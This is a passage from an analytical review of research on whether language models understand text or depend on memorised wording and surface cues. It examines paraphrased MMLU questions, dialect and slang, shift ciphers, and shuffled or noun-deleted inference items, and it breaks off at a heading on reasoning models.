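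GPT-4o's gain of 8.9 points on the paraphrases is also odd. It may have found them easier to read because it wrote them, but its original score may also be too low. The results by subject, which cover the same six models, imply an average original score of 66.0% instead of 61.5%. If the other four models' scores are right, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini must have averaged about 69% on the original questions, and GPT-4o's gain probably disappears. The average loss on indirect questions would then be 11.5 points, not the 7.0 that Reddy M and Karmakar emphasise.

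The subject results compare only the original and indirect versions. The last column again takes guessing as 25%.

| Subject | Original | Indirect | Points lost | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | 82.3% | 80.2% | 2.1 | 96% |
| Biology | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 | 85% |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5.1 | 69% |
| Computer science | 67.7% | 54.1% | 13.5 | 68% |
| Law | 63.5% | 43.7% | 19.8 | 49% |
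| Moral scenarios | 61.5% | 41.6% | 19.8 | 46% |

Reddy M and Karmakar count mathematics among the subjects least sensitive to wording, but the models' mathematics scores were already close to chance and could not fall much further. The models kept about the same share of their above-chance score in mathematics as in computer science. Each subject had only 16 or 17 questions, so even the largest fall amounts to about three questions per model.

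To measure exposure, Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 other MMLU questions, nine from each of the test's 57 subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the right answer, which was the case for 13.8% of the questions. They conclude that the largest falls came in the most exposed subjects.

Reddy M and Karmakar's own figures don't support that conclusion. None of the six reworded subjects is among the 15 with the most flagged questions, so at most two of the nine questions in each of the six were flagged. They rely instead on neighbouring subjects, using accounting in place of law and philosophy in place of moral scenarios. Across broader groups of subjects, science and mathematics had the most flagged questions and the humanities had the fewest, yet moral scenarios, a humanities subject, tied for the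 largest fall. They also left the questions they had searched for out of the rewording test, so no question has both an exposure result and a rewording result. This means they can't compare questions found on the web with questions not found there, which would isolate the effect of memory.

The indirect wording could also explain the large falls. A reader of the Juno question needs to know a fact about the calendar that the original did not require. A legal question may depend on the name of a doctrine, and replacing that name with a description can make the question much harder even for someone who knows the subject.

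A third experiment tested for memorisation more directly. The researchers hid one of the wrong answer options, told the model which option was correct and asked it to write the hidden one. On average, the models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time. This suggests memorisation, since a wrong answer could in principle be almost anything, but many are predictable. Someone who sees April, July and August offered alongside May could guess March or June. Reddy M and Karmakar also count a question as memorised if a model supplies its longest missing word, which gives a rate of 72.5%. A person who knows biology could often work out that word from the rest of the sentence. Trying both tasks on newly written questions would show how often models succeed without having seen the question before.

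### Changes of layout and changes of numbers

Earlier models could fail after much smaller changes. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each question the same but varied the layout, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Question". For LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between the best and worst layouts. Larger models, extra worked examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem.

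Such a gap is poor evidence about what the model knows, because the same model did well under another layout. It does show that a score from a single layout could be almost meaningless for models of that period. Layout is another confound in memory tests, since a model may fail a reworded question because its layout is unfamiliar.

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. These versions are not paraphrases, since new numbers usually change the right answer. A model that had learned the method should still solve them, but repeating a stored answer to the original problem would not work.

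Most of the models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One would expect this if the models partly remembered the published problems, although new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. GPT-4o did about as well as before. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added a plausible but irrelevant remark to the problems, scores fell by up to 65%, which suggests that some models were using every number in the text without working out whether each one mattered.

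Newer models seem less fragile, since model-written paraphrases did little harm to most models' performance in *Brittlebench*. A benchmark from November 2026 tests the leading models on changes to both wording and content.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. Some prompts are only text, such as simple sums or instructions to manipulate symbols by a rule. Others include an image, such as one where the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

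The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which requires four correct answers on each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 80.5% of the families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%.

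If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would complete only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It completed far more, so its errors must cluster in a few of them. In the families it failed, it still got roughly seven in ten answers right. If any small rewording could make it fail, its errors would be spread much more widely. It seems more likely that there are a few tasks it can do, but not reliably.

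The family score also mixes the effect of the changes with random variation between attempts at the same prompt, so the gap between 97% and 86% overstates the effect of rewording, perhaps by a lot. Comparing the family score with the share of single prompts that the model answers correctly in all four of four attempts would separate the two effects.

Most of the wrong answers (73%) come from errors in visual perception, which have little to do with reading. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more on text and symbols than on images. If the same split holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, its errors outside visual perception make up about 0.6% of its answers. The averages of 97% and 86% combine text with images, so they understate how reliable the leading models are on text, though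 they can't show by how much.

The exam has an advantage over ARC and MMLU for testing whether models rely on remembered wording. Kelly and colleagues wrote the prompts in 2026 and have published only about a fifth of them, so copies in the training data are unlikely to explain the high scores. The prompts are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because an original question qualified only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

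### People are swayed by wording too

One might object that we would still credit a person with comprehension if their answers varied a little with the wording. The psychologist Tom Hudson showed in 1983 that young children who cannot say how many more birds than worms there are can often say how many birds won't get a worm. They struggle with the phrase "how many more", not with the numbers. Similarly, a model that fails one paraphrase may misunderstand one expression and understand the rest.

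How much rewording changes people's answers depends on the task. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gave people standard and reworded personality questionnaires. Consistency between the two was 0.88 for agreeableness and 0.93 for openness, where anything above 0.8 counts as good. But the participants were highly educated and aged 18 to 30. A personality score also averages many items, so a person could change several answers with little effect on the score. And describing oneself consistently is a different skill from solving a reworded problem.

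People's answers to a question can change even when its wording stays the same. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and models, tested 70 people on questions such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if Ali was facing it and then turned right. When each person was later given the questions they had missed, in the same words, their second answers were only moderately consistent with their first. A fair comparison of people and models would therefore need repeated trials for both.

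*Humanity's First Exam* includes a human comparison, but only for single attempts. People averaged 90.8%, according to Faisal, below the leading models' 96% to 98%. The selection of questions favoured people, since each original question had to be one that an earlier model got wrong and at least three of four human raters got right. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each answer would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Real people's errors surely cluster, as the models' do, so they would get all 16 right more often than that, but it still makes little sense to judge the models' 86% against an assumed human score of 100%.

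The objection therefore holds against treating a few changed answers as proof that a model understands nothing. It is weaker when a model loses a large part of its score after a change that people would hardly notice, as LLaMA-2-13B did with punctuation and spacing.

### New words for a familiar problem

If a model passes a paraphrase test with checked rewordings and new answer options, and its score falls no more on old questions than on new ones, its answers do not depend on the exact wording. They may still depend on recognising a familiar type of problem.

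In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for only one of them at a time. If he leaves them unattended, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. A model trained on the puzzle often enough could recognise it in almost any wording, even with a fox, a hen and a bag of grain, and give the seven steps from memory. One crossing would be enough if the boat had room for all three, but a paraphrase never makes that change because it has to keep the original answer.

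Changing a problem's numbers, as in *GSM-Symbolic*, rules out more than rewording it does, because a model can no longer rely on a stored answer, though it can still use a stored method. *Humanity's First Exam* has the same limitation. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, but they based the question types on model failures that had spread on social media. A model trained on later posts of that sort could have learned to handle those types without seeing the exam's questions.

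## Slang, dialect and ciphers: testing forms that are rare in training text

A paraphrase usually replaces common words with other common words, so both wordings may be common in a model's training text. Rare forms are a better test of whether a model succeeds through pattern coverage or through a general skill, such as applying a decoding rule. If pattern coverage explains its success, accuracy should fall as a form becomes rarer, because the model has fewer examples to learn from. A model with a general skill should do about as well on a rare form as on a common one of equal difficulty.

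Rare and common forms are hard to match for difficulty, because rare forms are often harder to read. The comparison also fails when both scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. A steep curve doesn't prove pattern coverage either, because people also get better at skills they practise more.

### The same questions in other kinds of English

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program to rewrite the questions of three multiple-choice tests in six varieties of English. The program applies documented grammatical rules, such as changing "She is always studying" to "She always be studying" for African American English. The answer options stayed in standard English.

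Pan and colleagues counted the loss in two ways, and the choice matters a great deal. These are the results for Singaporean English on MMLU:

| Model | Standard English | Singaporean English | Net change | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 34.1% | 0.0 | 21.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 58.5% | −2.8 | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 68.7% | −2.8 | 11.2% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got right in standard English, so it leaves out every wrong answer that became right. Pan and colleagues emphasise this count and base their headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, on it. The omission matters for Gemma, which gained as many right answers in dialect as it lost. Gemma was only nine points above guessing, so many of its right answers were probably lucky.

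The net changes are also flawed, because the standard-English score covers nearly all the questions, while each dialect score covers only those that the program altered. For Chicano English, the program altered just 58% of the MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 6.1 points lower on these than it did in standard English. But it kept 95.2% of its right answers on the altered questions, so its net loss from the dialect can't be more than about 3.3 points. The rest of the gap must have arisen because the altered questions were harder even in standard English.

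The remaining loss is small but fairly consistent, and it follows the frequency prediction. Singaporean English, the least probable of the six varieties according to a separate language model, generally produced the largest losses. But the program also altered the most questions for this variety, so rarity and the amount of change rose together.

Rules for converting text into dialect may also produce poor imitations. *ReDial*, the dataset from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), has 1,216 pairs of reasoning prompts in standard and African American English, all written or checked by people. Models' performance fell more on these than on rule-made versions, partly because real speakers also follow different conversational habits. Pan and colleagues' figures may therefore be too low for real users. *Lost in the Request* (2026) may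 instead overstate the losses. It tested email assistants with instructions in dialect and found that performance fell on all three of its benchmarks, but it deliberately created a worst case by applying every dialect feature wherever it could occur. Performance fell even when the assistant had retrieved the right email, so failed searches were not the whole cause.

### Slang and what it signals

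Slang partly tests vocabulary. A reader can work out "b4" from its sound, but cannot tell from the word "arvo" alone that it is Australian slang for "afternoon". A model's failure to define an unfamiliar slang word is therefore weak evidence against comprehension. It is better evidence of comprehension if the model can work out the word's meaning from the sentence.

*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested whether models could define queer slang. Definitions were worst when the model saw only the term, and improved when it saw an example sentence or was told the term was slang. A competent reader would also need such context, since someone who sees only the word "tea" has no reason to think of gossip. The models scored about equally, although they had probably seen different amounts of Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary. If scores depended on how well the training text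 covered these terms, they should have differed more, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each model actually saw.

*Far Out* (2026) tests models on Australian and Indian English slang and describes slang comprehension as a significant blind spot even for the best systems. Larger models' scores differed by up to 0.1 between natural and artificial contexts, which may mean they had learned the words that usually surround a slang term better than its meaning.

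Understanding slang also includes understanding what it suggests about the writer. "See you 2morrow" and "See you tomorrow" mean the same thing, but the first seems more casual and its writer younger. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) had 217 people in Britain and 12 models rate 70 pairs of tweets, which differed in the spelling of one word, on how formal the tweet was and how careful and how old its writer was.

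GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.845 with people's, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. This mostly shows that GPT-5 can tell standard from non-standard spelling. Nguyen and Rosseel simulated a program that gave standard spellings 99 or 100 and all others 0 or 1, and it reached 0.717. They therefore also compared how far each rating fell when the spelling changed. On this measure, GPT-5 scored 0.524 and the simple program about zero. GPT-5's score also fell to about zero when they replaced the unusual spellings with invented words, so the model had been responding to the particular spellings.

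| Change in spelling | Fall in formality, people | Fall in formality, GPT-5 | Fall in carefulness, people | Fall in carefulness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for a sound ("l8") | 56 | 49 | 34 | 62 |
| Swapped letters ("certianly") | 30 | 33 | 50 | 72 |

People judged "l8" to be more informal than careless, presumably because the writer chose that spelling, while GPT-5 judged it to be more careless than informal, as if it were a typo. Most of the models could give the standard spelling of every word, so they could recover a word without fully grasping what its spelling conveyed. GPT-5's score also dropped from 0.524 to 0.166 when it saw each tweet alone, which is closer to how a chatbot encounters slang. But people also disagree about these differences. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at only 0.25 to 0.42, so a model should not be expected to reach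 1.

### Shift ciphers

A *shift cipher* replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places, k, further along the alphabet. With k = 3, "June" becomes "Mxqh". To decode it, the reader moves each letter back three places: M to J, x to u, q to n and h to e. If A is 0 and Z is 25, the rule is

original letter = (cipher letter − k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means that the count wraps round from A to Z. People call the cipher with k = 13 "rot-13", for "rotate by 13".

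All 25 shifts follow the same rule, but some appear online far more often than others. Puzzle forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers, and tutorials use rot-1 and rot-3, which Julius Caesar is said to have used. Rot-2 has no such history. Anyone who can shift letters by one and three places can presumably shift them by two, so these ciphers come close to varying frequency alone.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 shift ciphers. They gave it the size of the shift and one example, and asked for the answer without written steps. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and at least half in rot-13, but less than 3% in each of the other shifts, including 2% in rot-2. Unfamiliar tokens are unlikely to explain the failures, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of single-token words correctly in a separate test.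 These results are among the clearest evidence in the research that performance depends on which patterns the training text covered.

The decoded sentence mattered as well. In rot-13, GPT-4 got 51% of ordinary sentences right but only 13% of sentences with unlikely words in a shuffled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(sentence | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | sentence) × P(sentence)

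For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every sentence but one, so the second has no effect. When a decoder can't identify the letters with certainty, the first factor is above zero for several sentences, and the decoder tends to output the most ordinary one. In one rot-12 example, a sentence about something not exactly planned from the beginning was decoded as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

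The near-total failure on rot-2 counts more against comprehension than the preference for likely sentences does. Human readers also use their expectations to fill in damaged text, but the rot-2 failure has no such human parallel. The preference for likely sentences becomes a fault when the model ignores most of the letters and gives no sign of doubt.

### Memory, probability and careful work

McCoy and colleagues had mostly asked models for immediate answers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked models to decode single seven-letter words and write out each letter as they went. GPT-4's average accuracy over all shifts rose from almost zero to 32%.

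They then looked for signs of three processes. Memorisation should help most at rot-13, the most common shift. A preference for probable answers should raise accuracy when the answer is a real word and lower it when the answer is a string such as "xcbrouw". Step-by-step decoding with occasional errors should become less accurate as the number of steps grows. Because a decoder can move through the alphabet in either direction, a shift of k takes k or 26 − k steps per letter, whichever is smaller. If each step had a 1% chance of error, a decoder would get 93% of seven-letter words right at a shift of 1 or 25, but only 40% at a shift of 13.

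GPT-4 showed all three. Its accuracy fell towards the middle shifts and recovered at the end, as the third process predicts, except for a sharp peak at 13, where errors alone would have made it worst. Because Prabhakar and colleagues recorded the written letters as well as the final answers, their results show where each process acted. The table gives counts out of 100 words:

| Shift and word | Written letters right | Final answer right | Right answer after wrong letters |
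|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely word | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4, unlikely word | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13, likely word | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13, unlikely word | 16 | 26 | 19 |

At a shift of 13 (rot-13), GPT-4 got the letters right as often for unlikely words as for likely ones. The whole difference between 70 and 26 arose when it turned the letters into an answer and replaced near-misses with plausible words. It did this more successfully for rot-13 than for a shift of 4, perhaps because it could also go straight from the familiar cipher text to the word. A tester who read only the final answers would have greatly overestimated how well it decoded the letters.

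GPT-4 made almost no errors when Prabhakar and colleagues posed the same task with numbers in place of letters. It could evidently do the arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters.

### How the curve has flattened

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that it decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13 when the sentences were ordinary. A gap between the two reappeared with less likely sentences, and o1 used far more tokens on rot-12, the rarer shift, even where it was equally accurate on both. Its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

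Later results are better still. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) used Prabhakar and colleagues' task with 25 words for each of the 25 shifts. When simply told to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 8B got 0.8% right, Llama 3.1 405B 44.2%, GPT-4o 79.5% and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98.4%. Even if all ten of o3-mini's errors in 625 words fell on the 22 rarer shifts, it decoded 98.2% of those words, so the shift's frequency can have had little effect on its accuracy. But Chen and colleagues used only likely words, so the answer's probability might still have an effect.

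Models do less well when they have to discover the rule. For *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) showed 18 models three examples of a cipher and asked them to decode a new text without errors. The texts averaged 134 characters. Atbash, in the table, swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Polybius replaces each letter with its position in a grid.

| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash | Polybius | Average of nine ciphers |
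|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% | 3% | 0.4% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 1% | 0.4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 59% | 44% | 26% |
| o1 | 60% | 79% | 79% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 75% | 73% | 45% |

The first two models could decode little beyond the famous cipher. The other three had much flatter curves, and o1 did better on the two ciphers that are probably rarer. The low averages partly reflect the strict scoring, because a decoder that gets each character right 99.6% of the time would still make at least one error in about 40% of texts this long.

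Text that is rare on the web may still be common in training, though, because developers can generate large amounts of enciphered text and reward a model for decoding it. One of the nine ciphers imitates a puzzle that OpenAI used to demonstrate o1, and o1 solved 50% of those items while no other model solved more than 24%. Training on similar puzzles is one possible reason, although the smaller o1-mini solved only 3%.

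A cipher invented for the test avoids this problem. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the words in a task with unrelated words, so that "school" might always become "apple". In the control version, the replacement changed each time, which left no pattern to learn. With 20 solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B classified product reviews as positive or negative with 72.3% accuracy under the fixed cipher and 64.7% under the control. Scores were higher under the fixed cipher in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task, often by only a few points.

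The models had learned something new, but not necessarily the cipher. If "love" always becomes "today", a model can learn that reviews containing "today" are positive without connecting the word to "love". Fang and colleagues found only weak signs of decoding inside the models.

Ciphers can also lower accuracy for reasons other than missing memories. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) reports that enciphering texts lowered Gemma 4's accuracy by 15.2 points in most languages and by 8.1 points in languages that none of the tested models could identify, where there was little to remember. About half the usual loss may therefore come from the enciphered text being harder to process. The 8.1-point figure is shaky, because accuracy on the clean texts in those languages was only two points better than always giving the most common answer.

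### Reading the cipher or reading the decoded text

A model that decodes the June question on the page and then answers "May" has comprehended the enciphered request in the functional sense. One could object that it understood only its own translation, but nobody would say that a person who decoded the question with a pencil had failed to understand it.

Once a model has deciphered a question, it can work from the familiar wording, as it can after correcting a typo. A right answer then shows little beyond the ability to apply the cipher's rule, though that is a real general skill if the cipher uses a rare shift. To learn more, a tester would have to encipher a new question.

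GPT-4 had to write out each decoded letter to benefit from working step by step. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter but write only an asterisk, its accuracy fell to roughly what it was when it answered immediately. *Rashid* (2026) cites later work by Guo and colleagues in which models that had the rule for a shift cipher still could not reliably reason in the enciphered text.

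Models no longer need to write out text in some altered scripts in ordinary spelling before answering questions about it. *CyrillicQA* (Thureck and Rüdian, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 790 questions about common misconceptions, with two options each. The model got 91.1% right in ordinary spelling, 90.5% in the phonetic alphabet that dictionaries use, and 82.9% in English spelled by sound in Cyrillic letters, where "Luke" becomes "Лук". It produced only four tokens per answer, too few to write out the question first. Its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing was 98% as large in the phonetic alphabet as in ordinary spelling, and 80% as large in Cyrillic.

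That order fits the frequency prediction, since dictionaries print phonetic spellings beside ordinary ones and few people write English in Cyrillic. But the Cyrillic version also merges some English sounds, which makes it harder for any reader. Thureck and Rüdian add that GPT-5.2 may have seen the questions in training, in which case it could recall the answer after recognising only a name or two.

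If a model answers without first writing out the question in ordinary spelling, that is better evidence that different spellings lead to a shared internal state. But the model could still convert "Лук" to "Luke" internally and then rely on its familiarity with a question about *Star Wars*.

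## Control tests that remove or change the meaning

Misspelling, rewording or enciphering a question doesn't change its right answer. If the question is "Which month comes before June?", a model that notices only the word "June" and answers "May" would therefore pass all of these tests. To find out whether a model uses the rest of the question, a tester needs a control, which is a second set of altered texts for which the original answer is either wrong or impossible to work out. Removing the nouns leaves "Which comes before?", which nobody can answer, and replacing "before" with "after" makes "May" wrong.

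Suppose a model gets 90% of three-option questions right, 87% when they are misspelled, and 80% after a program deletes every noun. The 80% makes the 87% weak evidence of robust reading, because the model kept 82% of its above-chance score without the nouns. It got most of that score from something else, so typos in the nouns could not have lowered the score much.

### Shuffled words

Much of the research on such controls uses a task called *natural language inference*. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, or neutral if it does neither. If the premise is "The museum opened in May", then "The museum has opened" is an entailment, "The museum did not open" is a contradiction and "The museum is popular" is neutral. In the best-known dataset, MNLI, annotators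 wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise.

Around the start of 2021, three groups found that models often kept their answers when the words were out of order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each MNLI item, with no word left in its original place. For the items that RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, had labelled correctly in their normal order, it also gave the right label to 71% of the shuffled versions, compared with 33% expected from guessing. RoBERTa labelled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of all items, but this figure means little because random guessing would almost certainly get at least one of 100 versions right.

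Two experts on the task labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues had selected only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage.

*Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested three models of the BERT family on tasks with two possible answers, using only questions that the models had answered correctly. After the researchers shuffled the words in one sentence, the models still gave the right answer 76% to 89% of the time on five of the six tasks. The researchers also tried swapping just two nouns, which turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models kept 86% to 98% of their answers on the same five tasks. Keeping the same answer is not always a failure, since swapping two nouns in a film review seldom changes whether the review is favourable.

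In the sixth task, which was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the models' accuracy on shuffled sentences fell to 51%, almost exactly chance. They could evidently detect word order when a task depended on it.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, went further and argued that their altered texts had no right answer. They sorted the words of MNLI hypotheses alphabetically, and crowd workers judged 94% of a sample of sorted sentences to be meaningless. RoBERTa still gave the same label as before sorting in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%. Gupta and colleagues then trained models to reject such inputs, and Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to give low-confidence predictions on them, in both cases without lowering accuracy on normal text.

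Shuffling is an imperfect control because all the words are still there. A reader given "boats", "close", "bars" and "restaurants" can guess much of the sentence, which is presumably how one of the experts reached 58%. A model that still answers correctly may be ignoring the word order or reconstructing it. Deleting words, by contrast, removes information that no reader can restore with certainty.

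### Removing the nouns

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments with eight large language models, and with older models such as RoBERTa for comparison. In one test they deleted every noun from both the premise and the hypothesis, and in another they shuffled the words. In a third, called *hypothesis-only*, they removed the premise, so the model had to judge whether the hypothesis followed from a sentence it couldn't see.

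The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset built in three rounds in which annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. That method leaves fewer clues to the answer in the wording. The table shows the retained share R for each test. The researchers centred the language models' answer scores wherever these were available.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI | No nouns, ANLI | Shuffled, MNLI | Shuffled, ANLI | Hypothesis only, MNLI | Hypothesis only, ANLI |
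|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 | 29 | 33 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | – | – | – | – |

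When nouns were removed, the systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance score on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The same model can therefore look robust or fragile depending on the dataset. The two OLMo models, which differ in size but had the same training data, kept nearly the same share on MNLI, so size made little difference.

RoBERTa does surprisingly well on MNLI without the nouns. It got 77.7% right when trained and tested on items with the nouns removed, compared with 87.8% when trained and tested on the normal items.

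In the hypothesis-only columns, three of the six models tested kept a larger share of their performance on ANLI than on MNLI, even though models should do worse on ANLI's hypotheses alone if it contains fewer giveaways. Much of ANLI is based on Wikipedia passages, so these models may know whether some of the hypotheses are true without reading the premise.

### Shortcuts or memory

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might do well on damaged items because they remember the originals. Or they might use shortcuts that still work on the damaged text. Without nouns, the museum example becomes "The opened in" and "The did not open". Nobody can tell what opened, but "not" still suggests a contradiction, because annotators asked to contradict a sentence often negate it.

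Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memory in three ways. They had Qwen fill in a missing word from each item, which it did about as often for ANLI as for MNLI. They measured the probability the models assigned to the rarest words in each item, and OLMo's scores were highest on two rounds of ANLI. They also searched a public training dataset for exact sequences of 13 words. The training dataset contained text from 72% and 71% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of MNLI's, and from only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses in either dataset. The models were less robust on ANLI even though its source text was more familiar, which is the opposite of what the memory explanation predicts.

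They then compared items with familiar and unfamiliar premises within each dataset. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a difference larger than the margin of error, some in each direction, where chance would produce about 4. The average difference was less than one point.

To look for shortcuts, the researchers trained a simple program to predict the label from the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without seeing the premise. It got 54.3% of MNLI right. They called the items it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". If a model uses the same cues, damaging the input should lower its accuracy less on easy items, as long as the cues survive. For OLMo 3 32B, accuracy fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When the researchers instead kept only the nouns and verbs, which deletes "not", "never" and other function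 words, accuracy fell more on easy items than on hard ones.

Only the two OLMo models and Qwen showed this pattern clearly. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items without nouns, and Mistral showed no reliable difference. The training data of such models are secret, so the result does not rule out that they memorized MNLI.

### New items that no model had seen

The researchers therefore made 368 new items. They took the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two models that they were not testing wrote most of the hypotheses. Of these, 168 items followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and 148 avoided the best-known cues. The other 52 items each paired sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items on which the labels agreed. Negation appeared in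 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of those written to avoid the best-known cues.

If memory explained the robustness, it should disappear on new items. If shortcuts explained it, it should remain on the MNLI-style items and shrink on the others. The table gives R again:

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
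|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models did better on the MNLI-style items with the nouns removed, and all seven that were tested with the function words removed did worse. This agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations would be, because every model saw the same few hundred items. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, and most items had only one volunteer's label.

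Memory can't explain robustness on sentences written after the models' training, and the known cues don't fully explain it. Models kept 37% to 57% of their above-chance score on the cue-free items, and the cues added only 4 to 25 points to that. Some of the remainder may come from legitimate inference. If something rises in the premise and falls in the hypothesis, a careful reader can suspect a contradiction without knowing what it is.

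Every model got 93% to 98% of the undamaged cue-free items right, so models that use shortcuts when they are available can also draw the inference when the best-known shortcuts are missing.

### When knowledge replaces reading

A model can also answer correctly without the text because it already knows the answer. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions, each with passages from research papers that contain the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the passages for 1,519 yes-or-no questions but left the questions intact. They scored each model on how reliably it rated "yes" higher when that was the correct answer than when it was not, so a general bias towards "yes" did not lower the score.

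The five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance score when given no passage, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI when given only the hypotheses. Biomedical knowledge is the most likely explanation. Simple word cues don't account for the result, because a program trained on the wording of the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the more common answer. Deleting function words also did less harm than on MNLI, and models given only the nouns and verbs of the passages kept 83% to 96% of their above-chance score.

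A doctor might answer many BioASQ questions without reading the passages. Robustness on BioASQ is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the passages, though it may be good evidence of what the model already knows. A tester can measure how many questions the model can answer without the passages by asking each question once on its own.

### The reasoning model

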